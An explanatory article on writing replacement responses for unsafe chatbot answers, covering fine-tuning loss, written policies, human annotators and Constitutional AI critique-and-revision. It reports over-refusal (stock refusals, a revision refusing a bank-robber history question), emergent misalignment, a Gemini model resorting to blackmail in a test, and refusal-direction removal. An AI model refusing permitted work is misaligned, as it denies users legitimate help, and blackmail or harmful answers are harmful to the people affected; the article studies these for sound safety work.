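# Writing Replacement Responses for Unsafe Chatbot Answers: Human Writers and Model Rewriting

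## What a replacement response is and how it retrains a chatbot

A replacement response is the answer a chatbot should have given instead of an unsafe one. Developers collect these answers and retrain the chatbot on them, hoping it will handle similar requests better. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of example conversations, from which it learns, among other things, which requests to decline and how. A replacement response is one of these later examples, written to correct a real failure. A user, an automatic classifier or a reviewer reading logs identifies the unsafe answer, which is called the flagged turn.

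A person or a model then writes the better answer. The choice matters because the retrained chatbot picks up the author's phrasing, answer length and reasons along with the decision to decline.

### From the flagged turn to a training pair

Take an invented case. A user tells a chatbot that their partner has been distant for weeks, and the chatbot replies with sympathy. The user then asks for help reading the partner's private messages in secret, and the chatbot agrees. The developer's policy, also invented, has two lines:

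> Do not help anyone gain covert access to another person's messages, accounts or devices.
>
> Do help with the worry behind the request.

Real companies have rules much like the first line. For example, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits customers from using agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to monitor people's online activities "without notification or consent".

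To make a training pair, a reviewer cuts the conversation just before the flagged turn. Everything through the user's request, including the chatbot's earlier, sympathetic reply, becomes the input, and the new answer becomes the target. The reviewer discards the flagged turn and anything the user wrote after it, since those messages react to the answer that was replaced.

The training software normally computes the error only on the answer, so that the model learns to write answers and not to imitate users. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this for Meta's chat model of that year by setting the loss to zero on the user's prompt. For conversations with several turns, the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter describes two conventions, training on only the final chatbot turn or on every chatbot turn. Training on only the final turn seems better for flagged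 conversations, because the chatbot may have started to give in to the user a turn or two before the answer that somebody marked, and training on every turn would teach the model those earlier replies along with the correction.

### Why deleting the bad answer is not enough

Writing a replacement takes more work than deleting the bad answer, but deletion doesn't teach the model a better one. If the flagged answer exists only in the logs, deleting it doesn't change the model. If similar answers are in the training data, deleting them removes their influence, but the model's responses then depend on its pretraining and the remaining examples.

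Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared correcting bad training answers with deleting them. He trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Such training tends to cause emergent misalignment, in which the model starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. After training on the full mixture, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical answers lowered this to 26.8%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing those same answers with corrected ones lowered it to 19.5%. On medical questions held back from training, the model's advice also scored 12.9 points higher on a 100-point scale with correction than with deletion.

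The experiment compares only partial clean-ups, since three quarters of the bad answers stayed in the data under both treatments. It also used only three training runs per condition, with a very small trainable add-on to the model. Deletion does work in some settings. Epifano cites a study in which filtering removed emergent misalignment from a mixture of risky financial advice and chat. Some of the benefit came from having good medical answers in the data, since deleting the bad rows and adding correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1%.

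A second experiment by Epifano is closer to the situation of a developer whose faulty chatbot is already in use. He trained the misaligned model a little further, for 107 steps. Training on corrected answers brought the misaligned share down to 2.4%, compared with 14.9% for the same amount of training on generic chat. Correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections of the original ones, at 2.5%. This is encouraging for anyone writing replacement responses, because the next user will not repeat the flagged conversation word for word.

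Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update from June 2026, reports a similar result with a different model. The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from a larger Gemini model. The trained model had two odd traits: it doubted that the year was really 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For each trait, the team found a set of 5 to 10% of the prompts where replacing the answers with ones from other models made the trait disappear. Removing the same prompts entirely had almost no effect. The team calls these results preliminary and does not know exactly how the model still picks up the traits from the remaining data.

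### What the loss rewards

The usual way to train on a replacement response is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the model gives to a chosen response, token by token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Write *x* for the conversation so far and *y*₁, *y*₂, … for the tokens of the target. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = − Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

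The loss is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives the target tokens, with the sign changed. Each probability is conditioned on the conversation and the target tokens before it. Pretraining uses the same loss on different text. *STAR-S* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, uses masking to teach a model to recover from flawed reasoning without teaching it to produce the flaw. Its training examples contain deliberately flawed reasoning, which the model receives as input but the loss skips.

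Suppose the replacement response in the private-messages case were just three tokens, "I can't help". The probabilities below are made up, and the logarithms are natural.

| Target token | Probability before | −log p | Probability after | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| can't | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| help | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Whole answer | 0.0125 | 4.38 | 0.576 | 0.55 |

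The model would produce this exact answer about once in eighty tries before training and more than half the time afterwards. Most of the initial loss comes from "can't", the token where the answer turns from agreeing to declining, so the model has the most to learn there.

Suppose that after "I" the model gave a probability of 0.3 to "can" and 0.3 to "won't". Probabilities sum to one, so "can't" can rise only if other tokens fall. The gradient of this loss pushes down the score of each alternative in proportion to its current probability, so it pushes "won't" down as hard as "can", even though "I won't help" would also have declined the request. SFT has no term for meaning, so it trains the model toward the wording supplied, including whether the response apologizes, lectures, gives a reason or makes a suggestion. The model also learns how long the response should be, because a target normally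 ends with a stop token.

An answer in a foreign style is therefore harder for a model to learn than one it might have written itself. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, using Llama-3-8B and a small batch of harmful prompts. The initial loss was 6.74 for a fixed stock refusal, 7.09 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and 1.23 for natural responses that addressed the particular request. The gap is large, but the comparison does not separate the effects of style and length.

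This is one reason for the interest in on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained rather than text from people or other models. On-policy answers resemble what the model already tends to write, so training on them changes the model less. However, being on-policy does not make an answer good. When Zhang and colleagues gave harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, half of its answers opened with the words "I cannot provide information". A developer who sampled replacement responses from that model without further instruction would collect many refusals with the same stock opening.

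### The written policy and three kinds of response

A written policy, or specification, determines which answer is right, not the loss. In it, the developer sets out which requests and outputs are unsafe and how the model should respond. OpenAI's published Model Spec is a prominent example. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) divides the Model Spec's contents into hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, and defaults, which they can. The Model Spec also contains short worked examples, most of which pair a compliant answer with a violation, often for a request close to the boundary between the two.

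A good replacement response under one policy can be a bad one under another. Touvron and colleagues print a safety answer that an annotator wrote for Llama 2. In it, the chatbot declines a request for a brutal roast with swearing, explains that hurting someone's feelings on purpose is never acceptable, and recommends constructive feedback. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) discusses a milder request, from a balding computer science professor who wants to be roasted, and counts a refusal as a violation.

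Three kinds of response are common. A hard refusal is a short statement that the model will not help. A safe completion helps as far as the policy allows and leaves out the unsafe part. A full answer does what the user asked. For OpenAI's models, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses "safe-completion" more narrowly, to mean high-level guidance on restricted topics. It uses "refuse with redirection" for answers that decline, give a brief reason and offer alternatives. Both are safe completions under the broader definition above.

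The right kind of response depends on what else the user might legitimately want. In one Model Spec example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The compliant answer is to decline and offer help with appealing an insurance decision or finding a patient advocate. A bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" counts as a violation. In another example, a user asks how to multiply a tiny sample of a dangerous biological agent, and the same sentence is compliant because OpenAI considers a hard refusal appropriate for malicious intent.

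The private-messages case resembles the forged signature. A hard refusal would follow the first line of the invented policy but not the second. A full answer would break the first. A safe completion might read: "I can't help you read their messages without their knowledge. Weeks of distance are hard to live with, though, and I can help you work out how to bring it up." A full answer would be right if the same user had asked only how to start that conversation, or how to keep their own messages private from a partner.

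### Over-refusal

A chatbot newly trained on the forbidden request may also refuse that last one, because the two share most of their vocabulary. Refusing a request that the policy allows is called over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to the training pairs, from which a model learns to associate refusal with the linguistic cues in harmful requests, even though many of those cues are harmless. Researchers measure over-refusal with test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of innocent requests in risky-looking language (*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, 2026).

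The wording of the target affects how often this happens, even when the decision to decline stays the same. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on 256 unsafe requests with different versions of the answers. In one version, each answer opened with a stock refusal and then explained what was wrong with the request. Another version kept only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the safe XSTest prompts after training on the first version and 71% after training on the second. The model trained with the stock refusal would not explain how to blow up a balloon. Removing the refusal slightly increased compliance with harmful requests on one of two test sets, from 2% to 6%, but compliance on the other stayed at 2%.

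### After fine-tuning, and where the answers come from

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows SFT. The model generates its own answers, a reward model or judge model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yuan and colleagues, for example, multiply a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, so a clearly unsafe answer gets a score of zero however helpful it is.

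The earlier stage still strongly shapes the model. In another update from June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from RL. The finding surprised the team, which does not claim that it holds for other model families.

Replacement responses come from four main sources. Annotators and subject experts write them by hand, following the developer's guidelines. In critique and revision, a model criticises the unsafe answer and then rewrites it, and the developer keeps the rewrite. In context distillation, a model answers with a safety prompt in its context, and training then teaches it to answer the same way without the prompt. In policy-conditioned generation, a model, not necessarily the one being trained, writes the answer, often with its reasoning, with the relevant written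 policy in its context.

Four tests apply to all of them: quality, fit with the policy, cost, and how the retrained model generalizes. Quality means whether the answer would help the worried user. A warm, well-written reply can still violate the policy by revealing a way into the partner's phone. Cost includes checking the replies as well as writing them. Generalization is the hardest test. It covers, for instance, how the model treats an employer who wants to track an employee's location in secret, when nothing in the training data mentioned employers. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

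## Responses written by annotators and experts

The most direct way to get a replacement response is to have a person write it. The writer reads the conversation up to the flagged turn, works out what the policy allows and types an answer. Published projects have used crowd workers (people who take small paid tasks online), trained annotators, a professional author and, more recently, doctors and psychologists.

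### From guidelines to an approved answer

Touvron and colleagues describe how Meta organized this work for Llama 2. Under Meta's initial guidelines, an answer to a risky request should first address any immediate danger, then explain the risks to the user, then add further information if possible. It should be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, with harmlessness taking priority if these aims conflicted. Annotators also received a list of the kinds of answer to avoid, with examples.

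Candidates then took four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions, mostly on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the third, they graded and ranked answers to prompts, and had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, which Meta staff scored to assess the candidates' readiness. The second and third tests measured agreement with Meta, so the process favoured people who already saw sensitive topics as the company did.

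Llama 2's annotators wrote both the prompts, which were meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, and the safe and helpful answers to them. Meta used no data from its own users. By contrast, someone who repairs flagged turns has to read a real person's conversation. Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), from leaked documents, that people at OpenAI read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve the models, and that those chats can include sensitive personal information.

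Meta's content managers then audited the answers. They approved an answer if it fitted the conversation, followed the instructions in the prompt, had no writing errors and avoided the forbidden categories. They could fix small faults themselves, but if an answer needed major changes, they rejected it and told the writer why. Meta also revised the guidelines as it identified new risks. For a developer working on flagged turns, disagreement between writers is a good reason to revise the guidelines, because if two trained people answer the same request differently, the policy is probably unclear.

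In the private-messages case, a careful writer might submit this:

> I won't help you read their messages in secret, but after weeks of distance, it makes sense that you want to know what's going on. You could pick a quiet moment and start with what you've noticed: "You've seemed far away lately, and I miss you. Has something happened?" If you tell me more about what changed, I can help you work out what to say, or what to do if they don't want to talk.

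The answer declines in one sentence and spends the rest on the worry, as the second line of the invented policy requires. It also carries on from the chatbot's earlier sympathetic reply. A different writer might submit a lecture:

> Reading someone's private messages without consent seriously violates their privacy and may be a crime. Every healthy relationship depends on trust, and spying on a partner is a form of controlling behaviour. I urge you to ask yourself why you feel entitled to do this, respect your partner's boundaries, and consider professional counselling.

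This response doesn't break the first line of the policy, and its grammar is fine, so a hurried reviewer could approve it. But it accuses the user of controlling behaviour based on one question, and it offers almost no help with the partner's distance. Guidelines can encourage this kind of answer. A writer who followed Meta's instruction to explain the risks, and did little else, would write something similar.

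The opposite fault is a hard refusal:

> I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.

This answer is safe and quick to write, but it doesn't help the user, and training on a batch of such answers would teach the model to give a stock refusal. A small edit wouldn't fix either faulty answer, so under Meta's rules a reviewer should send both back.

### Early collections of safe responses

Some early open-domain chatbots, built to talk about anything, fell back on fixed safe replies. Facebook researchers added a safety layer to one of their chatbots so that it changed the subject when it detected unsafe input. *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) gives an example in which one speaker says that labradors make nice companions and, once grown, good meat, and the other says this is scary. The chatbot, answering for the first speaker, then suggests talking about perfectionism. Of the chatbots compared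 in the paper, this one ignored objections most often.

"SaFeRDialogues: Taking Feedback Gracefully after Conversational Safety Failures" uses examples written by paid crowd workers to teach a chatbot to respond well to objections. The researchers started with 7,049 conversation excerpts that ended in an unsafe message. One group of workers wrote objections to these messages. Another group answered the objections, with instructions to be polite, acknowledge the feedback and steer the conversation towards a friendlier topic. After a separate check, the researchers kept 7,881 of the 11,246 answers and discarded the other 30%. These answers are recoveries rather than replacement responses, because the unsafe message stays in the conversation and the answer comes two turns later.

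After training on these responses, the chatbot apologized in about 90% of its replies to objections, up from 19%. Crowd workers asked which version's replies would lead to a more civil conversation picked the retrained chatbot's 83% of the time. They had no statistically significant preference between its replies and replies written by people.

Because the apologies could also spread to conversations that did not call for them, the researchers mixed in an equal share of ordinary chat. In one variant, the ordinary examples included short descriptions of the speakers, but the recovery examples did not. That model used the word "sorry" in 25% of its replies in general conversation, and only 40% of those were appropriate. It had apparently learned to associate a missing description with someone being upset.

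A few months earlier, two OpenAI researchers, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), had tried a much smaller set of answers on GPT-3, which had no chat training. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, they chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down the position the model should take on each. They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history and technology. The other ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly, and the writer answered these from an outline. The answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" explains that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

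Human raters who did not know which model wrote each answer scored how well it matched the intended position. The retrained models scored higher than the originals at every size, and larger models improved more. The largest retrained model also had the lowest average toxicity score, followed by a control model trained on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, and then the original. On most capability tests, the retrained model stayed within one percentage point of the original. The words that the models most often used for women shifted from motherhood and a slur toward personality traits, but some new biases appeared, such as the word "tomboy".

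PALMS shows that training on a few dozen carefully written answers can greatly change how a raw pretrained model responds. The effect on a current chatbot would probably be smaller, since it has already been trained extensively on how to answer. The PALMS test questions also all came from the eight topics that the answers were meant to improve.

Developers can also use good answers without retraining the model. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, gave a model ten conversations with safe responses in its prompt, choosing the most relevant ones from a large public dataset. On unsafe conversations from the same dataset, human judges found the replies more prosocial than the model's replies without these examples in 71% of comparisons, and less prosocial in 9%. Developers could use this method temporarily while they collect enough responses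 to retrain.

By 2023 the collections were much larger. Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and used 27,540 from its own annotation vendors, because the smaller set gave better results. Touvron and colleagues report that the model quickly learned to address safety concerns and explain why a topic was sensitive, and that its safe answers were "often more detailed than what the average annotator writes". Meta stopped collecting safety examples after only a few thousand and switched to RL, with annotators comparing answers instead of writing them. In a manual check of 180 examples, not limited to safety, the model's answers were also often competitive with the annotators'.

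Touvron and colleagues' explanation is that annotators' writing varies a great deal. SFT teaches the model the worst writing along with the best, and the model can't learn to write better than the best annotators. People also tend to agree more about which of two answers is better than about how to write one. This explanation is plausible, but the remark about detail is an informal observation without figures, whereas OpenAI later ran a controlled comparison with human safety data. More detail is also not always better. Asked for a scam email, the finished Llama 2 model declined in two paragraphs and urged everyone to use the internet for positive purposes. Touvron and colleagues warn that the model may respond with "too many safety details".

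### Clinicians and mental-health conversations

Even if the average annotator no longer writes better responses than the model, a specialist might. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) describes the best-known attempt to use specialists. OpenAI had built a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them (psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners) did one or more of the following: wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts, analysed the model's responses, rated the safety of responses from different models, or advised on the approach. The updated model went live on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

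One published exchange shows the kind of answer OpenAI wanted. A user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model takes the fear seriously but tells the user plainly that no aircraft can do this, then offers a grounding exercise and suggests people to contact. An untrained writer could easily play along with the delusion or brush the person off.

OpenAI measured the change in three ways. It estimated how often responses in live traffic fell short of its written descriptions of good behaviour, and compared this rate with that of the 15 August version of GPT-5. It had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones. It also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations of each type.

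| Type of conversation | Drop in faulty responses, live traffic | Drop in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Automated test score, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

These are big improvements, but the effect of the clinicians' writing cannot be separated from the other changes. OpenAI does not say how many of the 170 wrote responses, how many they wrote, or whether the model trained on them. Ideal responses can also be used as reference answers in a test. Over the same period, the company updated its Model Spec, refined its descriptions of good and bad behaviour, and added crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks. It also redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer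 ones, as it had planned in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). For suicide and self-harm, it credits the drop measured in live traffic to both the new model and additional safeguards. The clinicians' ratings compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model that differs in many other ways.

The ratings are also not fully independent, because clinicians from one network helped shape the approach, wrote responses and rated the results. High ratings therefore partly reflect the model's shift toward views the network already held. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model, one on the clinicians' responses and one on responses from ordinary annotators, and have outside clinicians rate both without knowing which was which.

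The clinicians also disagreed among themselves. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians writing answers to the same message would probably differ more, because writing leaves more room for choice than a yes-or-no rating.

### When the human writer uses a chatbot

Studies that hire people to write responses assume that those people write the responses themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested that assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers a dollar each to summarize medical abstracts and collected 46 distinct summaries. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before such tools were common. It marked 21 of the 46 (46%) as machine-made, or 15 (33%) at a stricter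 threshold. Keystroke records supported the result, since the classifier marked none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. However, the sample was very small, and the researchers chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a language model.

A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), moved the summarizing task to Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and estimated that about a third of workers used a language model. Asking workers not to use one, and showing them the abstract as an image to prevent copying, cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. Summaries suspected to be machine-written were more alike than the others, but they also kept more of the essential keywords (40% against 31%). When the researchers told workers not to use a model, even the summaries that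 looked human kept fewer of these keywords.

In the newest measurement, suspected AI use differed greatly between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied the questions out and pasted long answers in, or who admitted using AI. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, asking participants not to use AI reduced the figure to zero. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well, as 29% of participants there gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. The suspected AI answers were longer, with a median of 31 words against 12, and more alike. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not be certain who had used a model.

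*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers said they had seen model-written ones. Nearly two thirds of those 44 took unusually fast completion as a sign of model use. Speed may be a poor filter, since the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 155 respondents to Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues' survey admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it.

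None of these studies looked at trained annotators writing safety responses, who may behave differently from workers paid a dollar. However, some contractors hired to train AI companies' models have used AI to do it, and OpenAI has fired several of them (Cox, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026).

When a worker uses a chatbot to write an answer, the main problem for the developer is that nobody has recorded where the answer came from. The chatbot's draft might be better than what the worker would have written, but the developer did not choose the model, has not seen the prompt and does not know whether the worker read the result. If the worker used the same chatbot that produced the flagged turn, patterns in its writing could return to the training data under the label "human-written". Developers who want model drafts can produce them openly and have people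 edit them, while those who want unaided human writing need to ask for it, choose the platform carefully and keep keystroke records.

### What people add and where they fail

Professional knowledge matters most when a response looks sensible but is wrong. If the user in the private-messages case had also mentioned being afraid of their partner, the careful response above would be bad advice, because raising the subject could put the user in danger. A counsellor who works with abused partners would see this at once and write a different response. A capable model might also avoid this mistake, but the counsellor can tell the developer how common the situation is and what victims do next.

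The same case also shows a gap in the policy. If the frightened user wants to check the partner's phone for an app that tracks them, the chatbot must not help under the first line of the invented policy, but should help with the worry under the second. Neither line covers whether the chatbot should explain how to look for tracking software on the user's own phone. Somebody has to decide, and should add the decision to the policy so that the next writer doesn't have to make it again.

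Human writers can supply local facts. In OpenAI's published exchange, the model suggests texting 988, a crisis line for people in the United States. A writer in Lisbon could give the Portuguese equivalent and check that the number still works.

Human writers tire, however, and late in a shift a stock refusal is much easier to write than a response that fits the conversation. Reading harmful text all day adds to the strain. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers from the Communications Workers of America, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among their working conditions. Skill alone does not remove these pressures. Nieman Lab found reporters with more than a decade of experience working by the hour on Outlier, a platform where people help improve AI models.

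Style varies between annotation companies as well as between individual writers. Touvron and colleagues found that data from different annotation vendors led to markedly different model performance. Having one person write all the responses, as in PALMS, avoids this variation, but the model then learns that person's habits.

Personal views enter a response most easily when the request is ambiguous. In an experiment with 165 US crowd workers, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports more disagreement on ambiguous texts and finds the workers less reliable than language models. The workers were labelling texts, but writers have to make the same kind of judgement before they write a response. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) makes a related criticism of *PALMS*, arguing that the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and evaluators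 all need attention. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions reflect a single, American cultural perspective. An audit would not have caught this because the reviewers checked the answers against those same positions.

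## Responses made by critique and revision

In critique and revision, a language model does most of the human writer's work. People supply a list of principles and a few examples, and the model criticises the unsafe answer using one of the principles, then rewrites it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022) and called their list of principles a constitution.

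### One round, step by step

Bai and colleagues began with a model that they had trained to be helpful but not to be harmless, so it complied with many harmful requests. They gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and then followed this procedure:

1. Sample an answer from the helpful model.
2. Draw one of 16 principles at random. Each principle has two parts, a critique request and a matching revision request.
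3. Add the critique request to the conversation and sample a critique.
4. Add the revision request and sample a revised answer.
5. Put the revised answer in place of the old one and go back to step 2, until there are four revisions.
6. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts paired with the revisions.

The training data does not include the critiques. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers put worked examples of both into its prompt.

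A developer with a flagged turn can skip the first step, because the unsafe answer already exists. In the private-messages case, suppose the draw produces the most general principle, which asks for ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model might write this critique:

> The response explains how to read another person's messages without consent. That violates the partner's privacy and could be a crime.

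The revision request then asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model might produce this:

> Secretly reading your partner's messages would violate their privacy, so I'd advise you not to do it. You could also face legal consequences.

This revision follows the first line of the invented policy but not the second, since it offers no help with the worry behind the request. Bai and colleagues print a very similar revision for a user who wants to break into a neighbour's wifi. Under another of their 16 principles, the model checks whether the answer sounds like something a sensitive friend or therapist would say. A second round with that principle would probably make the reply address the partner's distance again. The result therefore depends partly on which principles are drawn at random. A developer can reduce this dependence by using the lines of the written policy as the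 principles.

### What Anthropic trained in 2022

An earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted to fix this behavior, which they traced to their crowd workers rewarding evasive answers to harmful prompts.

The researchers used 182,831 provocative prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model generated the rest. Four revisions per prompt gave about 731,000 revised answers, and the researchers trained the new model on all of them, not just the last in each series. To keep it useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's own answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts, with two answers per prompt.

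The researchers scored the revisions with preference models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The harmlessness score rose with every revision and the helpfulness score fell. Part of that fall is acceptable, because carrying out a harmful request counts as helpful on this scale. When the researchers read the samples, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that later ones changed little. They also warn that these scores become less reliable at high values, so the steady rise over four rounds probably overstates the benefit of the later rounds.

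Crowd workers then talked to pairs of models and picked the better reply at each step. The model trained on revisions was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained with RL on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than both. The other two models had been trained with RL and this one had not, so the comparison was not a fair test of human feedback against model feedback. It also did not test human writing, because the people who supplied the harmlessness data had compared answers, not written them.

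Anthropic mainly wanted the supervised stage as preparation for RL. A model that already gives reasonable answers needs less RL, because more of its samples are worth rewarding. After a further stage of RL, in which a model judged harmlessness instead of people, the resulting assistant was less harmful than all three.

### Whether the critique matters

Asking for a critique roughly doubles the number of texts the model has to generate. Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique helped by also asking for revisions directly. Revisions that followed a critique got better harmlessness scores in small models, but the critique made almost no difference in large ones, up to 52 billion parameters.

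The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one printed example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first answer gives tips. The first critique correctly identifies the tips as a problem, but adds that stealing cheap items could hurt poorer communities. The revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. The second critique calls this answer perfect, but the model still rewrites it, with hardly any change. The third calls for stronger condemnation. The fourth states that discussing the law may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggests a child. The final answer still mentions food banks, but it no longer states that theft is illegal and now includes a reminder to behave ethically.

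A revision can improve a response even when the critique is wrong, probably because the revision request already includes an instruction to remove harmful content, and a capable model can do that without a diagnosis. A weaker model may need the fault identified first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway, partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. That benefit is doubtful when the critique is inaccurate, though a strange critique can still alert a reviewer to a strange revision.

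The test also measured only harmlessness, using a single score. If a critique had led the model to add the help missing from the private-messages revision, the answer would have improved, but its score might not have risen. A 52-billion-parameter model from 2022 is also a poor guide to how well current models criticise. A developer today would do better to repeat the comparison on a few hundred flagged turns, with reviewers checking each revision against the whole policy.

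### How capable the writer model must be

Two replications from 2025 tried the method on small open models. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, used Llama 3-8B, which has about a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. Zhang first taught it to follow instructions, then had it criticise and revise its own answers and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the final revisions. Finally, Zhang used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, on 5,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o.

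The share of harmful prompts that succeeded against the model fell from 71% to 42%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation on a ten-point scale, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by one point. The final model also showed signs of collapse, ending some answers by repeating the same polite closing lines with smiley faces. Zhang attributed this to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang did not clean the data and retrain to confirm it, and the DPO stage could have made the repetition worse.

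One of Zhang's examples shows a less visible problem, in which revision turns an answer that most policies would allow into an over-refusal. A user asks about the most effective bank robbers in history who got away with it, and the model starts a list with John Dillinger. The model's critique finds nothing offensive in the answer but objects that the question hints at admiration for criminals. The revision replaces the history with remarks about the seriousness of crime. The critique prompt had invited this because it included an instruction to point out harmful assumptions in the user's words. When GPT-4o later had to pick the less harmful of two new answers to the same question, it chose the one that declined to give any information.

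In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested critique and revision without retraining. They suppressed the tendency to refuse in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing one direction from the models' internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The two models based on Llama improved most, especially one that had learned to reason step by step from DeepSeek-R1. The ordinary Llama 3.1 model often recognised the harm but left the harmful content in and added a warning. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer better.

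Removing refusals damaged Qwen2.5 far more than the Llama models. Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, so the edit may have caused much of Qwen2.5's failure at critique. The format of the critique request may matter too, since Qwen2.5 could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. The results therefore don't show that Llama models are inherently better at critique.

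*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had commercial models critique and revise their own answers at the moment of use. In the GPT-4.1 family, the smallest model gained the most, perhaps only because its weaker first answers left more to fix. The model scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and writes a critique and revision only if a score falls below a threshold. This would suit flagged turns, because users and classifiers sometimes flag answers that the policy allows. Always asking for a rewrite will make some of those answers worse, as happened with the bank robbers.

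The writer model, which produces the replacement responses, must find the fault in an answer, remove the harmful part instead of attaching a warning, and write text clean enough to copy. Parameter count is only a rough guide to these abilities. The writer need not be the model being trained. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper on training models with different constitutions, used a Llama-based model with 405 billion parameters to criticise and revise training answers for Mistral-7B. Zhang likewise recommends using a stronger model to check or clean a small model's revisions. The drawback is that the smaller model then has to learn from answers in an unfamiliar style.

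### Revised answers as training data

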